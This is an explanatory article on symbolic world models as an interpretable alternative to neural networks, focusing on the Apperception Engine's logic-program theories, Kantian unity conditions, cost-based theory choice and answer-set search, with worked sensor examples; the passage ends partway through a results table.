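# Symbolic World Models as an Interpretable Alternative to Neural Networks

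## World models, logic programs and what it means to read one

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and, where there is an agent, the agent's action. The state is the model's description of the environment, such as the position of every piece on a board, the stock levels in a warehouse, or a long list of numbers that a neural network has computed from a camera image. The transition function, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, maps the state $s_t$ at time $t$ and the action $a_t$ to the next state. In most current world models this function is a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in millions or billions of numerical weights. Symbolic world models use logical rules or ordinary program code instead. They predict changes in objects and the relations between them rather than changes in pixels, a contrast drawn in the survey *World Model for Robot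 Learning* (2026).

A room with one switch and one lamp illustrates the parts of a world model. The state records whether the lamp is on. The action is to press the switch or leave it alone, and the transition function maps "lamp off, switch pressed" to "lamp on". Feeding each prediction back in as the current state produces a rollout, a simulated run of any length.

A world model lets a planner test actions before taking them, which can prevent mistakes. The planner can try many sequences of actions inside the model and score the final state that each one leads to. A world model can also reduce the number of interactions an agent needs to learn. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, cite an agent with a learned model that, after 100,000 interactions, performed about as well as a model-free agent trained on tens or hundreds of millions.

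An overseer, meaning a person or a second system that has to approve what an agent does, can use a world model to see the predicted outcome of a plan and stop the plan before it starts. Reading the model shows the overseer what the agent expects to happen, but not the agent's objective, because the objective is not part of the model. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the world model, which predicts, from the agent, which selects actions in light of an objective. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the agent as only a user of the model, so that any agent can plan with the same one.

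Long rollouts are hard on a model that is only nearly right. If each step goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, then, as Schwoebel and colleagues work out, a run of $t$ steps stays exact only about $(1-\epsilon)^t$ of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, that leaves about 60% of 50-step runs exact. A program that matches the true dynamics has no such decay. (A program with a wrong rule is no better off, of course: it goes wrong every time the rule applies.)

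### A three-line program

Logic programs describe a state as a set of atoms. An atom is a single statement, such as `on(lamp)`. Here `on` is a predicate, the name of a property, and `lamp` is the name of an object. A predicate can also name a relation, as in `controls(switch, lamp)`. Capital letters are variables and stand for any object, so `on(L)` is a pattern that fits every lamp. Rules and constraints then connect the patterns:

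```
press(S)                    =>   up(S)
up(S) and controls(S, L)    ->   on(L)
exactly one of:  on(L), off(L)
```

The top line is a causal rule. If someone presses a switch now, that switch will be up at the next time step. The middle line is a static rule, which concerns a single moment. Whenever a switch is up, every lamp it controls is on. The bottom line is a constraint that rules out a lamp being both on and off, or neither.

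The notation simplifies the language that Evans and colleagues designed for the Apperception Engine, a system that learns such programs. (Their 2019 version had no actions; the lamp program adds them.) Their language also includes a principle called the frame axiom: an atom stays true until something new becomes true that is incompatible with it. Without it, a programmer would need extra rules for everything that does not change. Starting with the lamp off and one press of the switch, the program runs like this:

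```
step 1    controls(switch, lamp)   off(lamp)                 action: press(switch)
step 2    controls(switch, lamp)   up(switch)   on(lamp)     action: none
step 3    controls(switch, lamp)   up(switch)   on(lamp)
```

The press makes `up(switch)` true at step 2, and the static rule adds `on(lamp)` in the same step. The constraint does not allow `on(lamp)` and `off(lamp)` to both be true, so `off(lamp)` does not carry over. `controls(switch, lamp)` does, because nothing contradicts it. Nobody acts at step 2, so the causal rule does not apply and the frame axiom carries the whole state into step 3.

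### Searching for a program that fits

A person wrote those three lines. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning in which a computer finds lines like them from examples. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains induction with a bag of balls. Someone who draws ten red balls may conclude that all the balls are red. An ILP system generalizes from examples in the same way, but its conclusions are logical rules.

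Inductive logic programming needs examples and background knowledge, both in logical form. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) gives an illustration in which "inductive" is paired with e, "logic" with c and "programming" with g. With background knowledge of how to split a word into its first letter and the rest, two rules fit these examples. If nothing follows the first letter, that letter is the answer. Otherwise, the answer is whatever the rules give for the rest of the word. The system has learned to find the last letter of a word of any length.

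ILP is part of a wider field, program synthesis, which searches for a program that meets a specification. The specification is usually a list of inputs with the right outputs. For a world model, it can be a recording that the program must regenerate when it runs. Evans and colleagues call this unsupervised program synthesis. They also require the program to satisfy four "unity conditions", which make its objects, properties and states form a coherent whole.

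Some extra requirement is necessary because many programs fit the same data. Suppose the recording of the lamp covers the wiring, the presses and the light, but not the position of the switch. The three steps above then fit a single rule just as well:

```
press(S) and controls(S, L)   =>   on(L)
```

This version doesn't use `up`. The recording doesn't determine whether switches have positions, so the answer depends on the learner's built-in preferences. The Apperception Engine prefers the theory with the fewest atoms, so it would favour the shorter of these two.

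### How much of a model a person can read

Evans and colleagues divide learned models into three groups by how much of them a person can read. Models in the first group represent the state as vectors of numbers and the dynamics as weights, so neither is readable. Those in the second have a symbolic state but use a neural network for the transition. A person could read `off(lamp)` before the press and `on(lamp)` after it without knowing why the state changed. The third group, which includes the Apperception Engine, represents the state as a set of atoms and the transition function as a set of rules, so a person can read both.

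The division dates from 2019 and still fits newer systems well. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models for software agents that work through text, and distinguishes two ways to use a large language model. In the first, the language model is itself the world model. Given a web page and a click, it predicts the next page in words, so the state is readable but the transition is opaque. In the second, the language model writes a program that serves as the world model. This makes the transition readable too, although the language model that wrote it is still opaque. Opaque transitions can be very accurate. The survey reports single-step accuracy of about 99% for fine-tuned language models in some highly structured text environments, but a reader can't see the reason for each prediction.

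Readability is also a matter of degree. Evans and colleagues concede in a footnote that logic programs get harder to read as they grow and as the learner invents more predicates, but maintain that even a large program is easier to understand than a large array of numbers. That is plausible, but they did not test it on readers. Readability also depends on the program's form. In a follow-up, *Making sense of raw input*, Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) argue that each atom and clause of a declarative program can count as a belief, while it is much less clear which beliefs, if any, a procedural program represents. For example, the rule `up(S) and controls(S, L) -> on(L)` is a complete claim about switches and lamps, whereas a line of Python may mean little without the lines that run before it.

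### Explaining afterwards, or building to be read

Researchers can make a model understandable by training it first and explaining it afterwards, which is called post-hoc interpretation, or by constraining its design so that whatever it learns is readable, which makes it interpretable by design. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two by testing whether the readable parts are used in computing the output, so that changing them changes the output. The lamp program passes this test because deleting its second line prevents the lamp from ever lighting.

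Explanations made after training often fail that test. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to detect some fact, such as whether the lamp is on, from a network's internal activity. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. Researchers can get firmer evidence by changing the network's internal parts and observing how the output changes. But Gao and colleagues write that these findings are so fine-grained that they are difficult to combine into an account of what the whole model does.

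Neural networks can also be interpretable by design. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a neural language model with a layer of human-understandable concepts between its main network and its output. The concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, and turning one up or down changes the text. On benchmarks, the model came within roughly 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that, at least at this size, a model can be made readable without losing a great deal of performance. However, a person reading Steerling-8B sees how much each concept contributed to an output, not rules about what follows from what, and part of the output bypasses the named concepts.

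The case for reading ordinary trained networks has improved. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Yet two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand whole networks. Google DeepMind's team did so in 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team has shifted its priorities towards monitoring models and tracing the causes of bad behaviour, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). These facts are compatible because a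 legible neuron is like a single predicate in a program, and someone who understands every predicate still has to work out how they combine.

### Four questions for an auditor

Calling a world model "interpretable" tells an auditor little. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that existing definitions do not even tell a designer how to build an interpretable model. It is more useful to ask what exists according to the model, why it predicts a given change, whether it is right outside the data, and whether its symbols mean what they seem to mean.

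The lamp program represents only switches, lamps, which switch controls which lamp, and each switch's position. It has no bulb or mains supply, so it cannot represent a burnt-out bulb or a power cut, whatever data it gets. Every world model leaves things out, but in a symbolic one a reader can see what is missing. A reader can also see why the lamp came on at step 2: the press raised the switch, and a raised switch lights its lamp. Each of these steps is a line in the program, so an auditor who doubts the explanation can identify which line to dispute.

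It is harder to tell whether a model is right outside its data. The literature often calls models "verified", which can mean either tested or proved. A tested model has reproduced the recorded transitions it was checked against, while a proved model has been shown to be correct for every case in a stated class. The lamp program would pass a test on any number of recordings in which people press the switch once. But it is wrong about ordinary switches, because none of its rules turns a lamp off, so a second press changes nothing. Someone reading the rules can find this fault in seconds.

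Most world models described as "verified" have only been tested. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), where programs model small video games, the main verifier replays every recorded attempt and checks that each predicted screen matches the recorded one cell for cell. This test is strict, but it covers only the moves that somebody made. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it runs without breaking declared invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state, and they acknowledge that this does not make its rules correct. When a weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, although none handled every branch of the rules correctly.

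Sokoban, a puzzle in which a man pushes blocks around a grid, is a clearer example. Evans and colleagues had their 2021 system learn the rules from ten short recordings. Three of the resulting theories perfectly predicted the unseen remainder of their recordings. The researchers then read all three and could confirm only one as correct on every possible map, of any size and with any number of objects. Reading therefore separated theories that the held-out data could not. This was proof by human inspection, which is weaker than a machine-checked proof, and it was possible only because the true rules of Sokoban are known. Nobody has the complete rules of a kitchen or a hospital ward, so a proof there can establish facts about the model, such as that its lamp never goes off, but not that the model fits the world.

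Renaming `up` to `p1` throughout the lamp program would not change its predictions, because the English word only helps the reader. If the learner invented a predicate, an auditor has to work out its meaning from the rules in which it appears. Even a familiar word can mislead when a neural network supplies the atoms from camera images. If the network reports `on(lamp)` whenever sunlight strikes the shade, the rules will receive false atoms even if they are correct. The link between a symbol and what it stands for in the raw data is its concept grounding, and no one can check it by reading the rules alone.

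## The Apperception Engine: theories and conditions of unity

The Apperception Engine takes a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a logic program that could have generated it. Evans and colleagues built it around a definition of what it means to "make sense" of such a sequence. In their view, a learner makes sense of the readings by constructing a theory that explains them and whose objects, properties and laws form a unified whole. Having such a theory lets the learner predict the next reading well, but prediction alone does not meet their definition.

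The requirement of unity comes from Immanuel Kant, who asked in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) what a mind has to do before it can experience a world. This question comes before questions about knowledge, because a mind has to represent an object before it can be right or wrong about it. In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) treats Kant's answer as a specification that a programmer can implement. The senses supply what Kant called intuitions, each of which represents a particular thing, such as this jumper, or one of its features at a particular time, such as its dirtiness now. Intuitions arrive unconnected, and the mind has to combine them into one world of lasting objects whose attributes change according to general laws.

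Suppose someone sees a jumper clean and then sees it dirty. As Evans reads Kant, that person needs a causal judgement to put the two perceptions in order, for example that wallowing in mud turns clothes from clean to dirty. Treating the two as incompatible takes a further judgement, that every garment is either clean or dirty and never both. The engine uses causal rules for the first judgement and constraints for the second. Kant also held that all objects belong to a single space. The engine imposes a much weaker condition, that relations must link every object to every other.

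### Theories and traces

A theory $\theta = (\phi, I, R, C)$ has four parts. The type signature $\phi$ lists the types, objects, predicates and variables the theory can use. For two sensors, it might contain the type "sensor", the objects `a` and `b`, and the predicates `on` and `off`. The initial conditions $I$ are atoms that hold at the first time step. $R$ is a set of static and causal rules, and $C$ is a set of constraints. A constraint can require each object to have exactly one of several properties, each pair of objects to stand in exactly one of several relations, or each object to have exactly one partner in some relation.

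Rules and constraints contain only variables, never the names of objects. A learner therefore can't write a rule for sensor `a` alone and has to find one that holds for every sensor. But it can add objects and predicates that don't appear in the data. Initial conditions are necessary because no reading gives the starting state of something that no sensor detects.

Running a theory generates its trace, an infinite sequence of states $A_1, A_2, \dots$ Each state $A_t$ is the smallest set of atoms that satisfies these conditions:

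- $A_1$ contains every atom in $I$.
- If the conditions of a static rule hold in $A_t$, its conclusion holds in $A_t$ too.
- If the conditions of a causal rule hold in $A_{t-1}$, its conclusion holds in $A_t$.
- An atom in $A_{t-1}$ stays in $A_t$ unless $A_t$ contains an atom incompatible with it.

The last condition is the frame axiom: an atom that was true at the previous time step stays true unless it is incompatible with an atom in $A_t$. Two atoms are incompatible if some constraint forbids both from being true at once. Because $A_t$ is the smallest set that satisfies these conditions, an atom is true only if the conditions require it. Each state therefore completely determines the next, and the language cannot express random transitions.

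A trace covers a sequence of observations $S_1, \dots, S_T$ if every observed atom appears in the trace at the right time, that is, if $S_t \subseteq A_t$ for every $t$ from 1 to $T$. A theory explains the sequence if its trace covers it. The observations can have gaps. The trace from a single run fills in later readings (prediction), earlier ones (retrodiction) and missing ones in between (imputation).

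A theory has only finitely many possible atoms, so its trace must sooner or later repeat. Evans and colleagues state this a little too strongly, as a theorem that the trace returns to its first state. One of their own examples contradicts it. Starting from `p(a)`, the rule `p(X) => q(X)` leads to `q(a)`, and the trace then stays there for ever. What does hold is that some state recurs and the trace cycles from that point on. The slip matters only to a program that waits for the first state to come back before it stops checking. The engine doesn't do that, because it runs each theory only for as many steps as the input has. (The price is that it would miss a constraint that breaks later.)

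### The four conditions of unity

Spatial unity requires that, in every state, a chain of relations leads from any object to any other. The relations need not be spatial. Evans's doctoral thesis, *Kant's Cognitive Architecture* (2020), uses the more accurate name "object connectedness".

Conceptual unity requires every predicate to appear in some constraint. Otherwise the predicate has no incompatible alternative, and the frame axiom keeps its atoms true forever once they become true. The three-line lamp program has this fault. Its one constraint covers `on` and `off` but not `up`, so a pressed switch can never come down again. Adding `down` and the constraint that exactly one of `up(S)` and `down(S)` holds would let a rule lower the switch. The constraint would also guarantee that each switch is in one position or the other in every state.

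Static unity requires every state to satisfy all the constraints and to contain everything the static rules imply. Temporal unity requires that whenever a causal rule's conditions hold, its conclusion holds at the next step.

Under Evans and colleagues' definition, a theory makes sense of a sequence if it explains the sequence and meets all four conditions of unity. The definition of a trace already guarantees temporal unity and the part of static unity that concerns rules, so the engine only has to check that the objects are connected, that every predicate has a constraint, and that no state breaks a constraint.

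Many theories can do both, and the engine prefers the cheapest. The cost of a theory is the number of atoms in its initial conditions plus the number of atoms in its rules:

$$\text{cost}(\theta) = |I| + \sum_{r \in R} (n_r + 1)$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of conditions in rule $r$, and the extra 1 is for its conclusion.

### Three theories of two sensors

Evans and colleagues illustrate the definitions with two sensors, `a` and `b`, over ten time steps. A dash marks a missing reading.

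| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | – | off | on | on | – | on | on | off | on | – |
| Sensor b | – | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | – | – |

The user supplies the constraint that every sensor is either on or off. One theory that fits treats each sensor as a small machine that cycles through three hidden states:

```
initially:   p2(a)   p1(b)   r(a,b)   r(b,a)

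p1(X) => p2(X)        p1(X) -> on(X)
p2(X) => p3(X)        p2(X) -> on(X)
p3(X) => p1(X)        p3(X) -> off(X)

exactly one of:  on(X), off(X)
exactly one of:  p1(X), p2(X), p3(X)
every X has exactly one Y with r(X,Y)
```

The predicates `p1`, `p2` and `p3` are invented. Both machines follow the same rules and never affect each other. They differ only because `a` starts one state ahead. The four initial atoms and six rules of two atoms each give a cost of $4 + 6 \times 2 = 16$. Two of those atoms use the relation `r`, which appears in no rule and is there only because spatial unity requires even independent things to be related.

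A different theory has no hidden states but adds a hidden object, `c`, which is a third cell that no sensor reading mentions. The three cells form a ring, and each one copies its left neighbour:

```
initially:   r(a,b)   r(b,c)   r(c,a)   off(c)   on(a)   on(b)

r(X,Y) and on(X)    =>   on(Y)
r(X,Y) and off(X)   =>   off(Y)

exactly one of:  on(X), off(X)
every X has exactly one Y with r(X,Y)
```

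Its cost is $6 + 2 \times 3 = 12$. The "off" moves around the ring, and the pattern in the readings has a gap whenever the "off" is in the unobserved cell.

In the last of the three, the sensors themselves move. Three hidden cells have fixed colours, and a sensor is on when it sits in a black cell and off when it sits in a white one:

```
initially:   part(a,c1)   part(b,c2)   r(c1,c2)   r(c2,c3)   r(c3,c1)
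             black(c1)    black(c2)    white(c3)

part(X,Y) and black(Y)   ->   on(X)
part(X,Y) and white(Y)   ->   off(X)
r(Y,Z) and part(X,Z)     =>   part(X,Y)

exactly one of:  on(X), off(X)
exactly one of:  black(Y), white(Y)
every sensor X is part of exactly one cell Y
every cell Y has exactly one cell Z with r(Y,Z)
```

This theory has a size of $8 + 3 \times 3 = 17$. Running the three theories by hand for three steps gives the following traces. Each theory then returns to its starting state.

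| Theory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machines | a in p2, b in p1 | a in p3, b in p2 | a in p1, b in p3 |
| Hidden cell | a on, b on, c off | a off, b on, c on | a on, b off, c on |
| Moving sensors | a in c1, b in c2 | a in c3, b in c1 | a in c2, b in c3 |
| Resulting readings | a on, b on | a off, b on | a on, b off |

The bottom row is the same for all three theories, and repeating it reproduces every reading in the data. The theories also fill the gaps identically, with both sensors on at steps 1 and 10, `a` off at step 5, and `b` off at step 9.

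The choice therefore depends on cost, which is lowest for the hidden-cell theory. Evans and colleagues leave constraints out of the cost, but including their atoms would give 22, 15 and 23, which leaves the ranking unchanged. When they ran the engine on this sequence, it found a compressed version of the state machines first and a variant of the hidden-cell theory later.

### Forcing a sensor off

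The three theories make the same predictions as long as nobody interferes with the sensors. Suppose someone forces sensor `a` off at step 4 only. The calculation below does not come from Evans and colleagues, whose 2019 language has no actions. In both the state-machine theory and the hidden-cell theory, a rule turns `a` on at step 4. The calculation suspends that rule for `a` at that step, makes `off(a)` true instead, and then applies the theory's rules as usual from there.

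| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, left alone | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| b, left alone | off | on | on | off | on | on | off |
| a forced off, state machines | on | **off** | off | on | on | off | on |
| b, state machines | off | on | on | off | on | on | off |
| a forced off, hidden cell | on | **off** | off | on | **off** | off | on |
| b, hidden cell | off | on | **off** | off | on | **off** | off |

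Bold marks each reading that differs from the undisturbed run. In the state-machine theory, only the forced reading changes. Sensor `a` is in state `p2` at step 4 whatever it shows, so it moves to `p3` at step 5 and both sensors continue as before. (If the intervention also pushed the machine itself into `p3`, `a` would be out of sync with the undisturbed run from then on, but `b` would still not change.) In the hidden-cell theory, the extra "off" enters the ring. Sensor `b` copies it at step 5, `c` at step 6, and it returns to `a` by step 7. Two "offs" now circulate instead of one, and the old pattern never returns.

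The moving-sensor theory agrees with the state machines here, because a sensor's reading has no effect on where anything moves. The cost formula therefore selects the only one of the three theories in which `a` influences `b`. A person who reads that theory will conclude that switching `a` off will switch `b` off one step later. This follows from the theory's rules, but it is false if the sensors are really independent. Forcing a single reading would reveal the error at the next step, whereas recording the untouched sensors for longer never would, because the three theories agree on all of those readings.

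The engine has no way to run that test. Evans's thesis calls it a "mere bystander" that receives input and never acts on what it has understood. The thesis also proposes handling nondeterministic environments by letting a theory add new atoms at any time step instead of only at the first. This is close to a notation for interventions, but adding `off(a)` at step 4 would not be enough. The usual rule would still produce `on(a)`, violating the constraint that a sensor is either on or off. A language for interventions also needs a way to disable a rule.

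### A theory for every sequence

Evans and colleagues prove that every sequence has a unified theory, as long as the data can satisfy the constraints that the user supplies. However, the theory constructed in their proof is useless. It has a separate predicate for each object at each time step, causal rules that link these predicates in a chain, and static rules that give whatever each sensor showed at that step. Spatial unity comes from one further object, a "world" of which everything else is a part. Rules are not allowed to name objects, but a predicate that only one object ever satisfies works as a name.

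For a single sensor that alternates between on and off for seven steps, the construction gives:

```
initially:   p1(a)   part(a,w)

p1(X) => p2(X)      p2(X) => p3(X)      ...      p6(X) => p7(X)
p1(X) -> on(X)      p2(X) -> off(X)     ...      p7(X) -> on(X)
```

This theory meets all four conditions of unity and fits all seven readings, but its rules only record those readings in order. No rule takes the sensor beyond `p7`, so the theory predicts it will stay on forever. The obvious alternative starts with `on(a)` and has the rules `on(X) => off(X)` and `off(X) => on(X)`. It predicts "off" at step 8.

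The recording has a cost of 28, and the alternating theory has a cost of 5. The gap widens with more data, because the same formula gives the recording a cost of $4T$ for a sequence of $T$ steps, while the alternating theory's cost stays at 5. On the ten steps of the two-sensor example, with the missing readings filled in, the construction has a cost of 80, compared with 12 for the theory with the hidden cell.

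Evans and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee for unity alone: if a unified theory explains a sequence, every object in the data appears in every state of the trace. The theory can therefore always give some value for each sensor, though not necessarily a useful one. In their example with the rule `p(X) => q(X)`, the only reading is `p(a)`, and from the second step onwards the theory describes `a` with `q`, which no sensor has reported.

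The conditions still help the engine, whose predictions got worse when Evans and colleagues switched them off. But they only rule out some candidate theories, and the engine chooses among the rest mainly by cost. Low cost is good evidence that a theory does more than record the data, but weaker evidence that it identifies the right causes, as the forced sensor shows.

### Constraints that the user must supply

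The engine's input is more than a list of readings. The user also has to say which observed predicates exclude each other, such as `on` and `off`. To see why, take one sensor that alternates for six steps, and suppose that the user supplies no constraints. The following theory then explains the data:

```
initially:   on(a)   off(a)

(no rules)

exactly one of:  on(X), p(X)
exactly one of:  off(X), q(X)
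```

The learner has invented `p` as the alternative to `on`, and `q` as the alternative to `off`. Every predicate now has a constraint, so the theory satisfies conceptual unity. But nothing makes `on` and `off` incompatible, so the sensor is both on and off at every step. The trace covers the data because each step contains every possible reading.

A preference for small theories makes this worse. The degenerate theory has size 2 and the alternating one has size 5, so the engine would choose the degenerate one. Counting the constraints would not change the choice, because the totals would be 6 and 7. For any sequence where the user gives no constraints, the learner can likewise put every observed atom into the initial conditions, give each predicate an invented opposite, and use no rules.

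Evans and colleagues therefore include constraints on the observed predicates in the task. The engine may add constraints but cannot remove any. These constraints are easy to specify for a light that is either on or off. But the engine then starts from human knowledge about which readings are alternatives, and an error in that knowledge would affect every theory it finds. For example, if a user declared "hot" and "wet" to be exclusive, no theory could describe something that is both, such as hot water.

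### How much of this is Kant

Evans considers the engine faithful to Kant at a high level. In Kant's account, the mind can make up any rules that produce a unified experience, just as the engine can construct any theory that satisfies the conditions of unity. The 2022 chapter assigns a component to each of Kant's faculties. Choice rules in the solver implement the imagination, which connects intuitions. A neural network implements the faculty that judges which concept an intuition falls under, and program synthesis implements the faculty that forms judgements.

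Kant scholars disagree about many of the points that a programmer has to settle, and Evans often settles them for good engineering reasons, which are not evidence about what Kant meant. One dispute concerns Kant's claim that whatever happens follows something else according to a rule. Béatrice Longuenesse takes this to mean that the mind is committed to looking for a rule, while Michael Friedman takes the stronger view that it must have one. Evans adopts Friedman's view without entering the textual debate, reasoning that a learner with only a belief in some undiscovered rule could not predict anything. The engine also writes its rules in explicit symbols so that people can check them and the engine can test them for unity, and it uses a simple logic to keep the search feasible.

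Evans also lists ways the engine falls short of Kant's theory. The engine receives the whole sequence at once, whereas the mind Kant describes makes sense of a continuing stream. Its sensors are lasting objects from the start, although Kant thought the mind has to construct such objects. Kant begins with space as a whole and divides it, while the engine builds space up from parts and represents only what contains what. The engine's logic has no negative judgements and no judgements about possibility or necessity. No part of the engine corresponds to self-consciousness.

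Evans left out Kant's Third Analogy because it would have made unified theories very hard to find. This principle requires any two objects that exist at the same time to influence each other, directly or through a chain of other objects. For the two sensors, it would rule out the state machines and the moving sensors, in which `a` and `b` don't influence each other. It would allow the ring with the hidden cell, in which `a` affects `b` directly and `b` affects `a` through `c`, even though the sensors may not be causally linked.

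The 2022 chapter goes further than the 2019 system in its treatment of time. Kant held that impressions arrive one after another and that the mind must work out which belong to the same moment. Evans gave the engine 50 separate readings from two noisy light sensors. Each neighbouring pair could be simultaneous or successive, which allows $2^{49}$ groupings, more than 500 trillion. The engine grouped the readings into moments, sorted the light levels into two classes, and invented a third sensor to explain how the classes changed. Here too, a degenerate solution met the unity conditions, by putting every light level into one class so that nothing ever changed. To exclude it, Evans had to add a preference for classifiers that make finer distinctions, and he acknowledges that Kant gives no guidance on how to choose between unified interpretations.

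There are few philosophical assessments of the engine. In a review of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Hyeongjoo Kim and Dieter Schönecker, Compston (2024) calls Evans's chapter the book's most striking contribution. But he asks whether Evans is justified in replacing Kant's pure intuitions, categories and principles with six basic relations: containment, comparison, inherence (an object's having an attribute), succession, simultaneity and incompatibility. He also finds the account of the light-sensor experiment too unclear to show how powerful the approach is. The first objection matters for the claim that the engine implements Kant, but has little bearing on whether it learns good models. The second applies to the chapter more than to the engine, which Evans and colleagues tested on many other tasks.

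Compston reports that other contributors to the same volume are more sceptical that a Kantian AI is possible, in one case because cognition as Kant understood it requires self-consciousness. The engine leaves out self-consciousness, which is not unusual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self*, some of Kant's ideas about the mind are now central to cognitive science, but many of the ideas that have had no influence concern consciousness of self. Soeteman (2022), in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, extended the engine to bring it closer to the *Critique*.

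At the end of his thesis, Evans makes the broader claim that any general and data-efficient learner must construct rules that satisfy Kant's unity conditions. He argues that a learner that needs little data must start with strong assumptions, and that one that works in many environments must start with assumptions that hold in all of them. He then states that the unity conditions are the only strong assumptions that hold in every environment, but offers no proof. The preference for simple theories is also an assumption that applies in every environment. It is independent of the unity conditions, and without it the engine could not distinguish a general law from a record of its observations.

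## The Apperception Engine: search, results and limits

Infinitely many theories could explain a short run of sensor readings, and the Apperception Engine searches for a simple one that also meets the conditions of unity. An outer loop produces larger and larger sets of candidate theories, and a general-purpose solver finds the simplest acceptable theory in each set.

### Templates and the solver

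A template defines one such set by listing the objects, predicates and variables that a theory may use and limiting the number of static rules, causal rules and conditions per rule. For the two sensors of the previous section, Evans and colleagues start from a template with one static rule, three causal rules and at most two conditions per rule. The engine then tries templates with an extra variable, longer rules, an invented predicate or an invented object, followed by combinations of these. This order ensures that it would eventually reach every possible template.

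The engine treats each template in the same way:

1. It translates the readings and the user's constraints into answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of atoms that satisfy all the rules given.
2. It adds an interpreter, also written in ASP, which runs a candidate theory and computes its trace up to the last reading.
3. It adds the unity conditions as prohibitions and the cost of the theory as a quantity to minimize.
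4. It passes everything to a solver called clingo, which searches for the initial conditions, rules and constraints that give the cheapest acceptable theory.
5. If clingo finds a theory, the engine keeps it if it is cheaper than the best one so far.

Three lines of ASP, with the names simplified, give an idea of how this works:

```
{ initially(A) } :- possible_atom(A).
:- unconnected(X, Y, T).
:~ initially(A). [1, A]
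```

The top line lets the solver include or leave out any possible atom as an initial condition. The middle line rejects every answer in which two objects are unconnected at some time step, which enforces spatial unity. The bottom line adds a penalty of 1 for each initial atom the solver includes.

The solver can choose rules just as freely, because the interpreter treats the rules of a theory as data. The causal rule `on(X) => off(X)` becomes two facts about an item called `r2`, one stating that its condition is `on(X)` and the other that its conclusion is `off(X)`, so the solver chooses a rule by choosing facts. Because the engine has only the results, it does abduction (inferring the starting facts from the results and known rules) and induction (inferring the rules from known facts and results) at the same time.

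Within one template, clingo is guaranteed to return one of the shortest acceptable theories. This guarantee does not extend across templates. A larger template sometimes contains a shorter theory, so the engine keeps searching after its first success and returns the best theory it has found when time runs out.

The starting template also affects which theory is smallest. On the two-sensor sequence, the compressed state machines and the variant of the hidden-cell theory that the engine found each use 15 atoms. The plain ring of three cells uses only 12, but the template for this run included an extra object, a "grid", that every theory had to connect to the rest. Linking the three cells to the grid adds three atoms, which brings the ring to 15 as well.

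### How fast the search grows

Clingo cannot work with variables directly. A first stage replaces the variables in each rule with every possible combination of objects, a step called instantiation. With $|O|$ objects and $|V|$ variables, there are at most $|O|^{|V|}$ combinations, or substitutions. Evans and colleagues estimate the number of atoms in the most expensive parts of the instantiated program as

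$$5 \times |O|^{|V|} \times N \times |U| \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of rules, $|U|$ is the number of different atoms that can be written with the available predicates and variables, and $t$ is the number of time steps.

*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) gives the initial template for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off. The template has 11 cells, three variables, two causal rules and the predicates `on`, `off` and `r`, where `r` relates two cells. Three variables allow three atoms with `on`, three with `off` and nine with `r`, so $|U|$ is 15. The table applies the estimate to this template and some variations on it, for ten time steps.

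| Objects | Variables | Substitutions | Atoms in the instantiated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 121 | 97,000 |
| 11 | 3 | 1,331 | 2 million |
| 11 | 4 | 14,641 | 35 million |
| 22 | 3 | 10,648 | 16 million |
| 100 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 1.5 billion |

Doubling the number of steps in a recording only doubles the size of the program, but adding a fourth variable makes it nearly 18 times as large. The program grows less steeply with the number of objects, but the growth is still serious because even a ten-by-ten picture has a hundred cells.

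Evans and colleagues reduce these numbers by giving each variable a type, which rules out substitutions that would put, for example, a letter where a sensor belongs. Types don't help with the cellular automata, where every object is a cell. The engine also skips theories that differ only in variable names or rule order. Adding constraints that follow logically from the others made the solver about 30% faster.

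Finding some unified theory for a given template is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the smallest such theory is in $\Sigma_2^P$, one level up, the class of problems an NP machine could solve if it also had instant answers to other NP problems. Both problems are harder than these classes suggest, because the difficulty is measured against the size of the program after instantiation, which is itself exponential in the number of variables.

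### Five kinds of puzzle

Evans and colleagues tested the engine on 356 tasks from five domains, with a limit of four hours per task on an ordinary desktop computer. A task counted as solved only if the engine got every hidden reading right. They chose this strict rule because the data contain no errors, so a simplest correct theory exists, and a near miss could come from a wrong theory. The rule also makes lucky guesses rare, since guessing the last state of 11 cells succeeds once in 2,048 attempts.

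| Domain | Tasks | Mean input (bits) | Mean memory (MB) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | 256 | 154.0 | 473 | 97.3% |
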